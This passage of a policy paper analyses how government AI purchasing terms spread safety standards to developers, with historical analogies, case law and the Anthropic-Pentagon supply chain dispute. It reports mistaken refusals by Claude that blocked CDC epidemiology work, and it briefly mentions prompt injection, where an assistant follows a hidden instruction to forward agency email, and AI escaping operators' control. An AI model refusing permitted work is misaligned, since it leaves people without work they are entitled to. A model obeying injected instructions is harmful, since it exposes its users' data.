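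The government's small share caused trouble later. Walberg (1968) reports that by early 1968 GSA was complaining of rising car prices and a lack of bids under the $1,500 limit, and was considering smaller and even foreign cars. In the model, the limit kept G low while costs rose, so leaving became more attractive to manufacturers. GSA had also stopped setting standards stricter than the general rules. In 1970 the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, recommended that GSA "again" set advanced standards for government vehicles, stricter than those for the public. The Department of Transportation could then learn from the government's experience before applying higher standards to every car.

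### Energy Star computers

Energy Star is a better example of a standard spreading without a mandate. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its voluntary computer program in June 1992, letting companies put the Energy Star logo on machines that switched to a low-power mode when idle. Eighteen firms, including Apple and IBM, had signed up by the time *Asleep on the Job* described the program.

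On April 21, 1993, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy qualifying equipment. *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market* explains that the requirement applied to microcomputers, monitors and associated printers bought after October 18 of that year. *Executive Order 12845* (Federal Register, 1993) gave the government's buying power as a reason for the policy and called the government the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment.

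The federal government could be the largest buyer of computers and still have a modest share of the market, and the order did not give a percentage. EPA put annual federal spending on computer hardware and software at more than $4.1 billion. That was a lot of money to a company such as IBM, but businesses and households together bought far more.

By the end of 1994, more than 2,000 models qualified and all the major manufacturers were taking part. Private customers could buy the same machines. No law required manufacturers to build them, and even after Congress put the purchasing rule into the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the rule covered only what federal agencies bought. So legislation can't explain the spread, although it can explain much of what happened with cars.

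The model explains it fairly easily. Manufacturers already built power-saving features into laptops to extend battery life, so D was small. The extra parts cost little, so c was also small. A separate line of government computers would have needed its own stock, testing and support, despite being almost identical. Private customers also had reason to like the change, since it reduced their electricity bills and the logo made it visible.

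How much the order achieved is somewhat uncertain, because eighteen firms had joined before there was any purchasing rule, and A may already have been close to zero or negative for them. The order probably brought in the slower companies and led the others to qualify more of their models, but the number of the 2,000 models due to the order is hard to estimate without a comparable country that had the label and no purchasing rule.

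A feature can also spread without people using it. According to *Product Purchasing and Computer Power Management for Federal Agencies*, a later executive order directed agencies to activate the sleep settings on computers they owned. The government had for years required the computers it bought to have this feature, but some of its staff evidently had it switched off. An AI developer could likewise build a safeguard into a model for everyone but let private customers turn it off.

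### The Orange Book

The Defense Department's standard for secure computers produced a different result at each level of difficulty. The department published the standard, *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, in 1983 and revised it in 1985. People called it the Orange Book because of its orange cover. It rated systems from D, for those that met no higher level, up to A1.

A C2 system had to identify each user, control who could open which files, and record what people did. A B1 system also had to label information by its sensitivity and enforce the labels, so that a user couldn't copy a secret file into an unclassified one. A1 required mathematical methods to show that the design was secure. A 1987 federal policy, which officials shortened to "C2 by '92", called for C2 protection by 1992 on many government systems with several users.

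Digital Equipment Corporation, then a major computer manufacturer, made all three choices in the model. It built C2 features into VMS, the operating system it sold to everyone. For B1, it sold a separate security-enhanced version of VMS. It also spent years developing a system meant to reach A1, then canceled it in 1990, when it expected too few sales to justify the cost.

The C2 features, such as individual accounts and a record of who changed what, were useful to private customers like banks. Banks had less use for B1's labels, which stop an employee from pasting text between documents. Applying B1 to everyone would have annoyed most customers, which made A high and a separate version worthwhile. At A1, even the government market was too small to cover the cost.

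The government's market share was also shrinking as businesses and households bought personal computers, so companies had less reason to design their main products around the government's needs. No later law required private computers to meet the Orange Book's standards. C2 features spread because other customers wanted them too. By the early 2000s, the government had replaced the Orange Book with the Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme.

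Microsoft's experience shows a weakness in C2's success. Its Windows NT 3.5, a mainstream product, received a C2 rating in 1995, but the evaluators had tested it without a network connection, and most businesses bought it to run on a network. Although the product was nominally the same, the rating was weak evidence of how secure their computers were. An AI evaluation has the same problem if it tests a model without web browsing and the model is then sold with it.

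### Connected devices

The *IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020* is a purchasing rule for the "internet of things", which here means network-connected devices such as cameras, thermostats and sensors, but not laptops or smartphones. The act required NIST to write security guidelines for agencies' use of these devices. Since December 2022, agencies generally may not buy or use a device that would prevent them from following the guidelines, unless their chief information officer grants a waiver.

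A manufacturer of security cameras would usually find it cheaper to put some of these features in all its cameras than to make a separate model for the government. Once its engineers have written software that can receive secure updates, installing it on another camera costs almost nothing, while a separate model would need its own stock and its own updates. Features that need better chips are less likely to spread, because the chips would add a real cost to every cheap camera sold to households.

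It is hard to credit the act with better consumer devices, though, because other laws regulate those devices directly. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices sold there since January 2020, before the federal act became law. The United Kingdom banned universal default passwords on consumer devices in April 2024. If a camera now comes with its own unique password, those laws are a more obvious reason than a possible sale to a federal agency. The federal government is also a minor buyer of doorbells and baby monitors, so their manufacturers could ignore the act.

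### Software attestations

In September 2022, OMB tried to influence how companies develop software by instructing agencies to use a company's software only if the company attested that it followed secure development practices based on NIST's guidance. These practices included protecting the computers engineers use to build the software and checking code for known flaws.

The seller's-choice model predicts that this standard would spread very widely. A company normally uses the same engineers, tools and code for its government and private customers, so running a separate, more secure development process for the government would be expensive. The government's attestation form also let a company sign for everything it made instead of naming individual products. A hospital that bought the same program as the government would benefit from the same precautions.

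But companies mostly assessed themselves, as under the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules, and some had probably followed the practices for years and only had to sign the form. So the number of signed forms wouldn't show how far the practices had spread.

The rule also had a large exemption. In June 2023, OMB told agencies that they didn't need attestations for open-source software they obtained freely, or for free proprietary products available to the public, such as web browsers. This is reasonable because nobody can make an unpaid volunteer sign a federal form. But some of the most widely used software is free, and a flaw in a browser can expose as many people as a flaw in a paid product. M-26-04 already exempts free, open-source LLMs. If an AI rule also exempted free proprietary products, its coverage would depend too much on whether a product was free or cost even $1.

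The government released its standard attestation form in March 2024, and agencies began collecting forms for critical software that June. About a year and a half later, in January 2026, OMB withdrew the government-wide requirement and let agencies choose their own approach, which could still include the form.

That was too short for a fair test of spread, and it suggests that the model should account for how long a rule lasts. A company pays much of A at the start, when it rebuilds its development process, while G arrives over several years. If the rebuild costs $12 million and government sales bring in $5 million a year, the company comes out ahead if the rule lasts three years but loses $2 million if the government drops it after two, unless the changes help the company in other ways. Executive rules are easier to withdraw than statutes, so a cautious seller might do the minimum for its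 government customers and wait to see whether the rule lasts.

### One model for all customers

AI developers have a stronger reason than car manufacturers to sell the same product to everyone. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but the developer can then serve millions of customers with copies of the same weights. If a contract requires a change to the training, F includes the cost of creating and maintaining a second model. Giving the changed model to each additional private customer costs almost nothing, unless that customer dislikes the change.

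However, developers can make a government version without repeating the full training, and the documented versions differ in how much they change. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI announced in January 2025, lets an agency run ChatGPT in its own section of Microsoft's cloud. This gives the agency more control over security and data, but the model at launch was GPT-4o, the same one the public was using. Microsoft changed the hosting more in 2024, when it set up a copy of GPT-4 for U.S. intelligence agencies in a cloud cut off from the internet.

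A developer can also offer the government the same model under different terms. In 2024, Anthropic began allowing exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies, for example so that they could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. It kept other restrictions, including those on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations.

In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers. Anthropic said that these models refuse less often than its ordinary models when working with classified information, and that they handle intelligence documents, certain languages and cybersecurity data better. It also said that they went through the same safety testing as its other models. A government version like this is still more permissive in some respects than the version on general sale.

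These examples all come from American developers' own announcements, so outsiders can't easily check the differences. They still show that S can be low when an agency wants different hosting, different terms or fewer refusals. The table applies the model to several duties a contract might include.

| Contract duty | Cheapest way to comply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Test the shared model once | The test spreads, but the fix may not |
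| Train the model to resist hidden instructions in documents | Change the shared model | Spreads, if private customers don't object |
| Keep government data on separate servers | Separate hosting | Splits |
| Report incidents involving government data | A separate reporting process | Splits |
| Remove refusals that obstruct government work | Different settings or a fine-tuned version | Splits |
| Protect the weights from theft | Guard only the copies the contract covers, if it allows this | Depends on the wording |

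Testing looks like the best candidate for spreading, because the developer learns about the model it sells to everyone, but the fix for a problem found in testing may reach only the agency. If a test shows that the model can write working malicious code, the developer could add a filter to the agency's chatbot and change nothing for private customers. Retraining the shared model would protect more people, but it could also make the model less useful to legitimate security companies, and losing their business would be part of A. A drafter who wants the fix to spread has to require a change to the shared model, not only to the service that the agency uses.

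The contract's wording matters even more for model weights. If the government's copy of a model is in a well-guarded data center and an identical copy is on a less secure server, a thief will take the less secure copy. A contract that covers only the government's copy would let the developer spend its security budget there, where it does little to prevent theft. Requiring protection for every copy would prevent this.

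Drafters could go further and require sellers to offer agencies the same model and safeguards they offer everyone else. A seller would then have to either apply the standard to all its customers or stop selling to the government, and the standard would spread whenever A was below G. In the earlier example of separate servers and staff, the developer would apply the term to everyone and still earn $5 million. But if its government profit fell from $50 million to $40 million, complying would lose it $5 million, so it would leave. The agency would get no chatbot from that developer, and private customers would keep the product they already had.

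## What legal and political limits apply when a buyer regulates through its contracts?

A contract term might require a developer to give its private customers the same safeguards it gives an agency. Such a term controls private sales as well as the government's purchase, so it needs firmer legal authority than an ordinary decision about what to buy. The federal government has a lot of freedom as a customer. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court compared it to a private business that can decide whom to deal with and on what terms. That comparison gets weaker as a term becomes less related to the product itself. Courts have worked out most of the limits in cases about wages, strikes and vaccines, but their reasoning also applies to AI.

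### Economy and efficiency

The president's main power over purchasing comes from a 1949 law usually called the Procurement Act. The law is meant to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services, and it lets the president issue policies he considers necessary to carry it out. An order about contractors therefore needs some connection to economy and efficiency, but courts disagree about how close it must be.

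*AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) is the leading case for requiring only a loose connection between a purchasing order and economy and efficiency. To slow inflation, President Carter required companies with federal contracts worth more than $5 million to certify that they followed his wage and price guidelines, which were voluntary for everyone else. Unions sued, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order. It found a "sufficiently close nexus" with economy and efficiency because contractors that held down pay and prices would probably charge the government less. The order also affected contractors' private business, since the guidelines weren't limited to government work. The court added that its decision did not give the president unlimited authority.

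The same court struck down an order by President Clinton in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). The order would have barred companies from certain federal contracts if they hired permanent replacements for lawful strikers. The administration argued that strikes with permanent replacements last longer and make contractors less reliable. But federal labor law lets employers hire permanent replacements, and the court held that a president couldn't use contracts to take that option away. The court didn't decide whether the order was connected closely enough with economy and efficiency.

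President Biden's 2021 vaccine requirement for contractors led some appeals courts to read the Procurement Act more strictly. The requirement covered employees who worked on federal contracts and others who shared a workplace with them. The government argued that contracts would run more smoothly because vaccinated workers would miss fewer days. In *Georgia v. President* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit found that the order probably exceeded the president's authority. The judges reasoned that agencies can include requirements that a particular project needs, but this one applied to a huge range of contracts whatever the work was. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), reading the Act as a way to make the government's own purchasing efficient, not contractors' employees. The Fifth Circuit worried that the government's logic would let a president regulate the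 weight of contractors' employees, since obesity also causes absences. The Ninth Circuit disagreed with all three but later withdrew its ruling because Biden had ended the requirement.

Courts also split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors. The Tenth Circuit sided with the government in 2024, and the Fifth Circuit did so in 2025, even though it had ruled against the vaccine requirement. One difference was that employers set wages, while vaccination is an employee's personal medical decision. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the wage order in *Nebraska v. Su* (2024) because it read the phrase about economy and efficiency as a statement of the law's purpose, not a grant of power. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Tenth Circuit case, and President Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025, so the disagreement about the president's power remains.

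### Three AI rules under the Procurement Act

A presidential order telling agencies to buy only LLMs whose developers had tested them for prompt injection would probably survive in any of these courts, because an assistant that follows a hidden instruction to forward an agency's email is a worse product, and the order would cover only products the government buys. OMB's M-26-04 is similar in that it calls for truthful answers from the LLMs that agencies buy.

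The order would be harder to defend if the test were about biological weapons. An assistant that passes such a test won't do the agency's paperwork any better or more cheaply. The government could argue that an intruder might misuse an employee's account, but the test would mostly benefit people outside the agency.

Suppose the order required the developer to take security measures. Protecting the servers that hold an agency's data is closely connected to the purchase. Protecting the weights of the purchased model is also defensible, because a thief could study a stolen copy for weaknesses to use against the agency. The connection is much weaker for the weights of a model that the developer hasn't released. The government would have to argue that a company whose best model has been stolen is a less dependable supplier. That resembles the argument about healthy workers, which most courts rejected.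 The courts that upheld the minimum wage might be more receptive, since security, like pay, is the employer's decision.

A limit on unrelated training runs would be the hardest of the three to justify. Such a limit might bar a developer from selling to any agency unless it got federal approval before training any very large model, including models the government never planned to buy. The wage and price guidelines in *Kahn* also covered contractors' private business, but the government could expect them to lower the prices it paid. A limit on training would more likely raise prices or delay better products. The government could say that it was preventing a disaster that would cost it a great deal, but it could say the same of almost any safety rule for any industry.

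*Reich* would be less of an obstacle for now, because Congress hasn't given developers a right to train large models. If Congress passed a law allowing such training under certain conditions, a president would have trouble adding stricter ones through contracts.

### What an act of Congress changes

A company-wide duty in a defense authorization act wouldn't have to pass the economy and efficiency test. That test limits what a president can do with the power Congress granted in 1949, and Congress can grant more power. Congress could require security for unreleased models simply because it considers their theft a danger to the country. This is the legal advantage of S. 5601 and S. 4656 over an executive order with the same duties.

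In Part B of Section 889, Congress already restricted which telecommunications equipment contractors can use, even in work unrelated to their government contracts. Huawei, which the section names, challenged it as a punishment without trial, and a federal court in Texas rejected the challenge in 2020.

A statute also limits the officials who use it. If Congress authorized the Pentagon to demand reports about model theft, the Secretary of Defense couldn't use that power to cap training runs. The statute's wording therefore matters a great deal, as Anthropic's two lawsuits later showed.

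### Funding conditions and speech

Congress must respect the Constitution when it attaches conditions to money. The main case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AID v. AOSI*, 2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would make it harder to work with people at high risk of infection. The Supreme Court held that the condition violated the First Amendment.

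The Court distinguished conditions that define what a program pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. The government could refuse to pay for the promotion of prostitution, but it couldn't make a group profess the government's view as its own, because a group that professed that view in its government work couldn't then contradict it in its privately funded work.

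If an agency buys a chatbot and requires politically neutral answers, the condition looks safe under *AID v. AOSI* because the agency is choosing what its own staff will use. The condition would be much more doubtful if the agency would buy only from a company that made all its public chatbots neutral by the government's definition, because the agency would be using a sale to control what the company's products tell everyone else. Requiring the company to publicly endorse the government's AI policy would be closer still to the condition the Court struck down.

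Most safety duties are easier to defend because they mainly regulate conduct. Locking a server room or limiting employees' access to weights doesn't require anyone to express an opinion. Reporting duties are less clear. A law that makes a company write something does compel speech, but a confidential report of a stolen model states a fact rather than a belief. Whether training a model is itself expression is unsettled. *AID v. AOSI* concerned grants, so courts would have to decide how fully its reasoning applies to purchases. In a brief supporting Anthropic, TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' group, made the related argument that the Pentagon had imposed unconstitutional conditions outside the relevant contracting.

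### When a state buys

States don't need the Procurement Act to set contract terms, but federal law can override state law. Courts therefore ask whether a state is buying something or regulating companies through its purchases.

Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) because it added a state punishment to the penalties already in federal law. The rule depended on a company's labor record everywhere it operated and had little to do with the quality of what Wisconsin bought.

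The Court allowed a different condition in the *Boston Harbor* case (1993). A Massachusetts agency paying for a large cleanup of the harbor required every contractor on the project to accept a labor agreement that banned strikes. A private owner might well have wanted the same protection against delays, and the condition applied only to that project.

In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions on Burma and given the president control over them, so the Court held that the state law interfered with federal policy, even though the state was acting as a buyer.

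California could rely on *Boston Harbor* if it required a transcription tool to protect recordings of state meetings. Its proposed certifications are closer to *Gould*, because they could cover products the state doesn't buy. But *Gould* and *Crosby* both involved federal laws on the same subject, and Congress hasn't passed a general AI safety law that California could interfere with. If Congress passed one with its own penalties, a state that refused to buy from companies that broke that law would be in much the same position as Wisconsin in *Gould*.

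President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws directs officials to propose a federal law that would override many of those laws but leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on "procurement and use of AI". This exception applies only to the proposed law. The order doesn't expressly protect purchasing rules from its other measures, which include a Justice Department task force to sue states and restrictions on some federal broadband money. The exception also may not cover a condition on a seller's whole business, because a court might decide that such a condition is really a regulation, whatever the state calls it.

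### Anthropic's use limits

The most important test of federal purchasing power over an AI developer was a dispute in which the developer wanted more restrictions than the buyer did. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon was discussing the use of Claude on its GenAI.mil service in fall 2025 when it told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.

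The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military decisions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

The two remaining restrictions existed only in the contract. The court found that Anthropic couldn't enforce them by technical means, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut off a model once the military had deployed it.

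On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either essential or a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On March 3 he issued formal designations under two statutes, and six days later Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

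### Two statutes and two results

Section 3252 of the military code lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Anthropic challenged its designation under this section in California, where the court temporarily blocked the designation in March and struck it down on August 27. The judge read the statute as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, not an open disagreement about contract terms.

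The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found procedural failures. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measures were available, but the record contained no real discussion of any. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating with Anthropic.

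The court held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it notice and a chance to respond. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among its reasons. The day after the designation, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

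The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic challenged this designation in the D.C. Circuit, which refused to suspend it in April and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25.

The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating its design, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, but they considered what a supplier does to a product, not why. They accepted that the California court had reasonably read the other statute to require hostile intent.

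Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should be read in line with the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that a company could qualify for designation merely because it can send software updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The statute requires the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, but the majority deferred to him and accepted his wish for a "clean break" instead of a review of each system that used Claude.

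The two courts also disagreed about the First Amendment. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, which relied on timing. Anthropic had publicly argued for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept expanding their relationship, and the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks failed. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted over the contract, not the speech. This explains the timing well, but it is less helpful in explaining why Hegseth went beyond the Pentagon's own purchases and told contractors to end all their business with Anthropic, an order that was part of the evidence in California.

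On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

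The California court's permanent injunction and the FASCSA designation are both in effect for now, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### Penalties that affect a company's other business

The government used several penalties of different breadth against Anthropic, and the courts treated them differently.

| Government action | What it affected | Result by late November 2026 |
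|---|---|---|
| Choosing another AI supplier | The Pentagon's own purchases | Anthropic didn't dispute the Pentagon's right to do this |
| Section 3252 designation | Products for the Pentagon's national security systems | Struck down in California |
| FASCSA designation | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |
| Orders by agencies to carry out the president's directive | Civilian agencies' use of Claude | Several struck down in California |
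| Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" | Military contractors' private dealings with Anthropic | Struck down in California |

The ban on commercial activity was the closest to a company-wide penalty. Under Hegseth's announcement, an aircraft manufacturer that used Claude only to answer questions from airline passengers would have had to stop or risk its military contracts. The government conceded in court that no statute authorized the ban and didn't defend it. An AI safety rule with the same kind of penalty would also fail unless Congress authorized the penalty.

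The concession came months after the announcement. In the meantime, the announcement led several law firms to suggest that military contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The California judge also pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly, by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it. A company that suspected this would find it very hard to prove.

Even the narrower FASCSA ban can affect private business. Federal purchasing rules prohibit a contractor from using the banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review asks whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude and indirectly supports military work. A contractor with shared staff and software might remove Claude everywhere because separating the uses would cost too much. The ban would then spread to the contractor's private work, much as a safety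 feature spreads when a seller makes one version of its product instead of two.

Anthropic's evidence in California suggests that a government penalty can cost a company far more than losing a contract. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions, if reinstated, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The government offered no evidence against the estimate. The D.C. Circuit, however, was skeptical about the harm to Anthropic's reputation because investors had reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion since the ban.

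A penalty of that size could make a developer take a safety duty seriously even if it cared little about federal revenue, but it could also pressure the developer to remove safeguards. Drafters who want strong penalties should define the violation, give the company notice and a chance to respond, and state whether the penalty covers contractors' private dealings. The California court required prior notice for Anthropic because it was an American company with substantial federal business and nobody had shown an emergency. The D.C. Circuit, reviewing the other designation, thought a chance to respond afterward was enough. A statute that set out its own procedure would leave less room for that disagreement.

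### The buyer also chooses the content

A buyer that can attach safety duties to a purchase can also demand weaker safeguards. Outside the military, for example, GSA's draft clause of March 2026 would have barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

The government had two main reasons for wanting terms like this. The first was that officials answer to elected leaders and the courts, so a private company shouldn't decide which lawful tasks they can perform. The second was that refusals can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A question about how a disease spreads might look suspicious from an anonymous customer but be routine for an epidemiologist. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of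 California, Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was unhappy with the result.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and other critics objected that GSA's term would weaken safeguards. They had a strong case, because few laws require an AI model to refuse anything, so most of a developer's safety policies are discretionary. GSA's wording did not clearly distinguish a refusal to write malicious code, which is usually the developer's choice, from a mistaken refusal to discuss a disease. The model also can't reliably verify who is typing, so someone who stole an employee's password would get the same compliant system as the employee.

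GSA could have addressed its practical concern with a narrower term. It might have required the vendor to fix, within a set number of days, any refusal that blocks an agency's authorized work, while keeping safeguards against serious crimes. An agency with an unusual need, such as one whose security team studies malicious code, could have requested an exception in writing.

GSA later moved away from the March approach, and its final clause requires contractors to tell agencies when guardrails are weakened. The Pentagon adopted its "any lawful use" policy separately, in January 2026, so a developer that sells to both could face different expectations about the same model.

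These changes took place under one administration, and a new one could change the content again without changing the scope. If a rule covered every LLM an agency buys, one president could use it to require tests for dangerous capabilities, and the next could use it to forbid the refusals that developers added because of those tests. Congress could prevent this by writing both the scope and the duties into a statute, but it would then have to amend the statute when the technology changed.

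### How long the rules last

Most of the current federal AI purchasing terms are easy to replace. GSA adopted its clause as a class deviation, so sellers can't rely on the September wording lasting long.

OMB's M-26-04 expires in December 2027, two years after its publication, so agencies will need a new instruction by then if OMB wants the requirements to continue. The deadline could be useful because officials will have to reconsider a definition of LLMs that may be outdated. But it also gives sellers a reason to delay expensive changes in the hope that the requirements will lapse.

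Earlier contractor orders had no such end date, but presidents withdrew them anyway. The vaccine requirement lasted about 20 months, and courts had blocked much of it for most of that time. The $15 minimum wage lasted just under four years, and OMB's government-wide software attestation requirement lasted less than four. By contrast, Congress enacted the original version of Section 3252 in the defense authorization act for 2011, and Hegseth used it 15 years later against a kind of product that its drafters hadn't considered.

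Contract terms can remain binding after the policy that required them expires. Suppose an agency signs a one-year contract in November 2027, with two one-year options to extend it, and includes the terms that memo M-26-04 requires. The memo expires a month later, but the seller must still meet those terms until November 2028. When the agency decides whether to use its first option, it could keep the terms or offer to drop them in return for a lower price.

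## How does a purchasing test compare with tests based on compute, revenue or capability?

A general AI law can cover developers that have never sold anything to a government, so it needs a test other than purchasing to define its scope. Most laws and bills on frontier models use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many add a test of the company's size, such as its revenue or research spending. A few depend on capability, meaning what a model can do.

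### The state and EU definitions

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It is a "large frontier developer", with the heaviest duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

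New York's RAISE Act originally used a threshold of $100 million in a developer's spending on computing. Amendments in 2026 aligned it with California's combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois lawmakers also combined compute with revenue in SB 315, which they passed before the first federal draft appeared in June, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A Utah bill with California's two thresholds died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

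The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because the legal standard is capability and compute is evidence of it, the developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

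Engineers often estimate a language model's training compute with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both.

### The federal proposals

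In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and two revenue thresholds. A company with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year was a frontier developer, and one with more than $500 million was a large frontier developer.

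Their bill of July 23, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the compute line but changes the money tests:

- frontier developer: C > 10^26
- large frontier developer: C > 10^26, R > $50 million and E ≥ $1 billion
- very large frontier developer: C > 10^26, R > $5 billion and E ≥ $10 billion

C is the compute for a model the company has trained or started to train. R is gross revenue and E is AI development spending, both totaled over the previous 36 months and including affiliates. Each higher tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year, and licensed verifiers also assess the very large ones. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use at a frontier developer of any size.

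The July bill's tests treat young companies differently from the June draft's. The June draft would not have covered a startup that has no revenue but has spent $3 billion of its investors' money and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The July bill would put that startup in the lowest tier and require a safety framework only once the startup's revenue over three years passed $50 million.

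The bill's tiers depend on compute and money, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes it as setting obligations according to what a system can do. The clearest federal example of a capability test is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Latta of Ohio offered to the defense authorization act in June. It would protect companies from antitrust suits when they share information about AI security risks or agree to delay a risky model. Covered risks include AI's potential to substantially help someone develop a biological weapon or to escape its operators' control. The amendment has no compute, revenue or purchasing test.

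None of these federal texts is law. Latta's filing, like the Jackson amendment, shows only what one member proposed. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act except its referral to two committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. She published an outline on November 19, but not the full text. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first, so its sponsors may well propose different thresholds in the new Congress.

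### Five points of comparison

The purchasing test in this table counts any government purchase, whatever the price.

| | Government purchase | Training compute | Revenue or research spending | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the most capable developers? | Only if they sell to the government | Usually, but it can miss efficient models | Usually, but it can miss new companies | Yes, if the tests are good |
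| When does it first apply? | At the bid or sale | When training starts | When the accounts pass the line | After someone tests the model |
| Who can verify it? | The public, for ordinary direct contracts | The developer, and officials with access to its records | Auditors | Specialists with access to the model |
| How can a company avoid it? | Stop selling to the government | Train a smaller model on a larger one's answers | Move revenue or costs between companies | Test badly or not at all |
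| How does it age? | Needs no updating, but changes with what agencies buy | Loses accuracy as training methods improve | Covers more companies as the industry grows | Needs new tests as models improve |

### Coverage and timing

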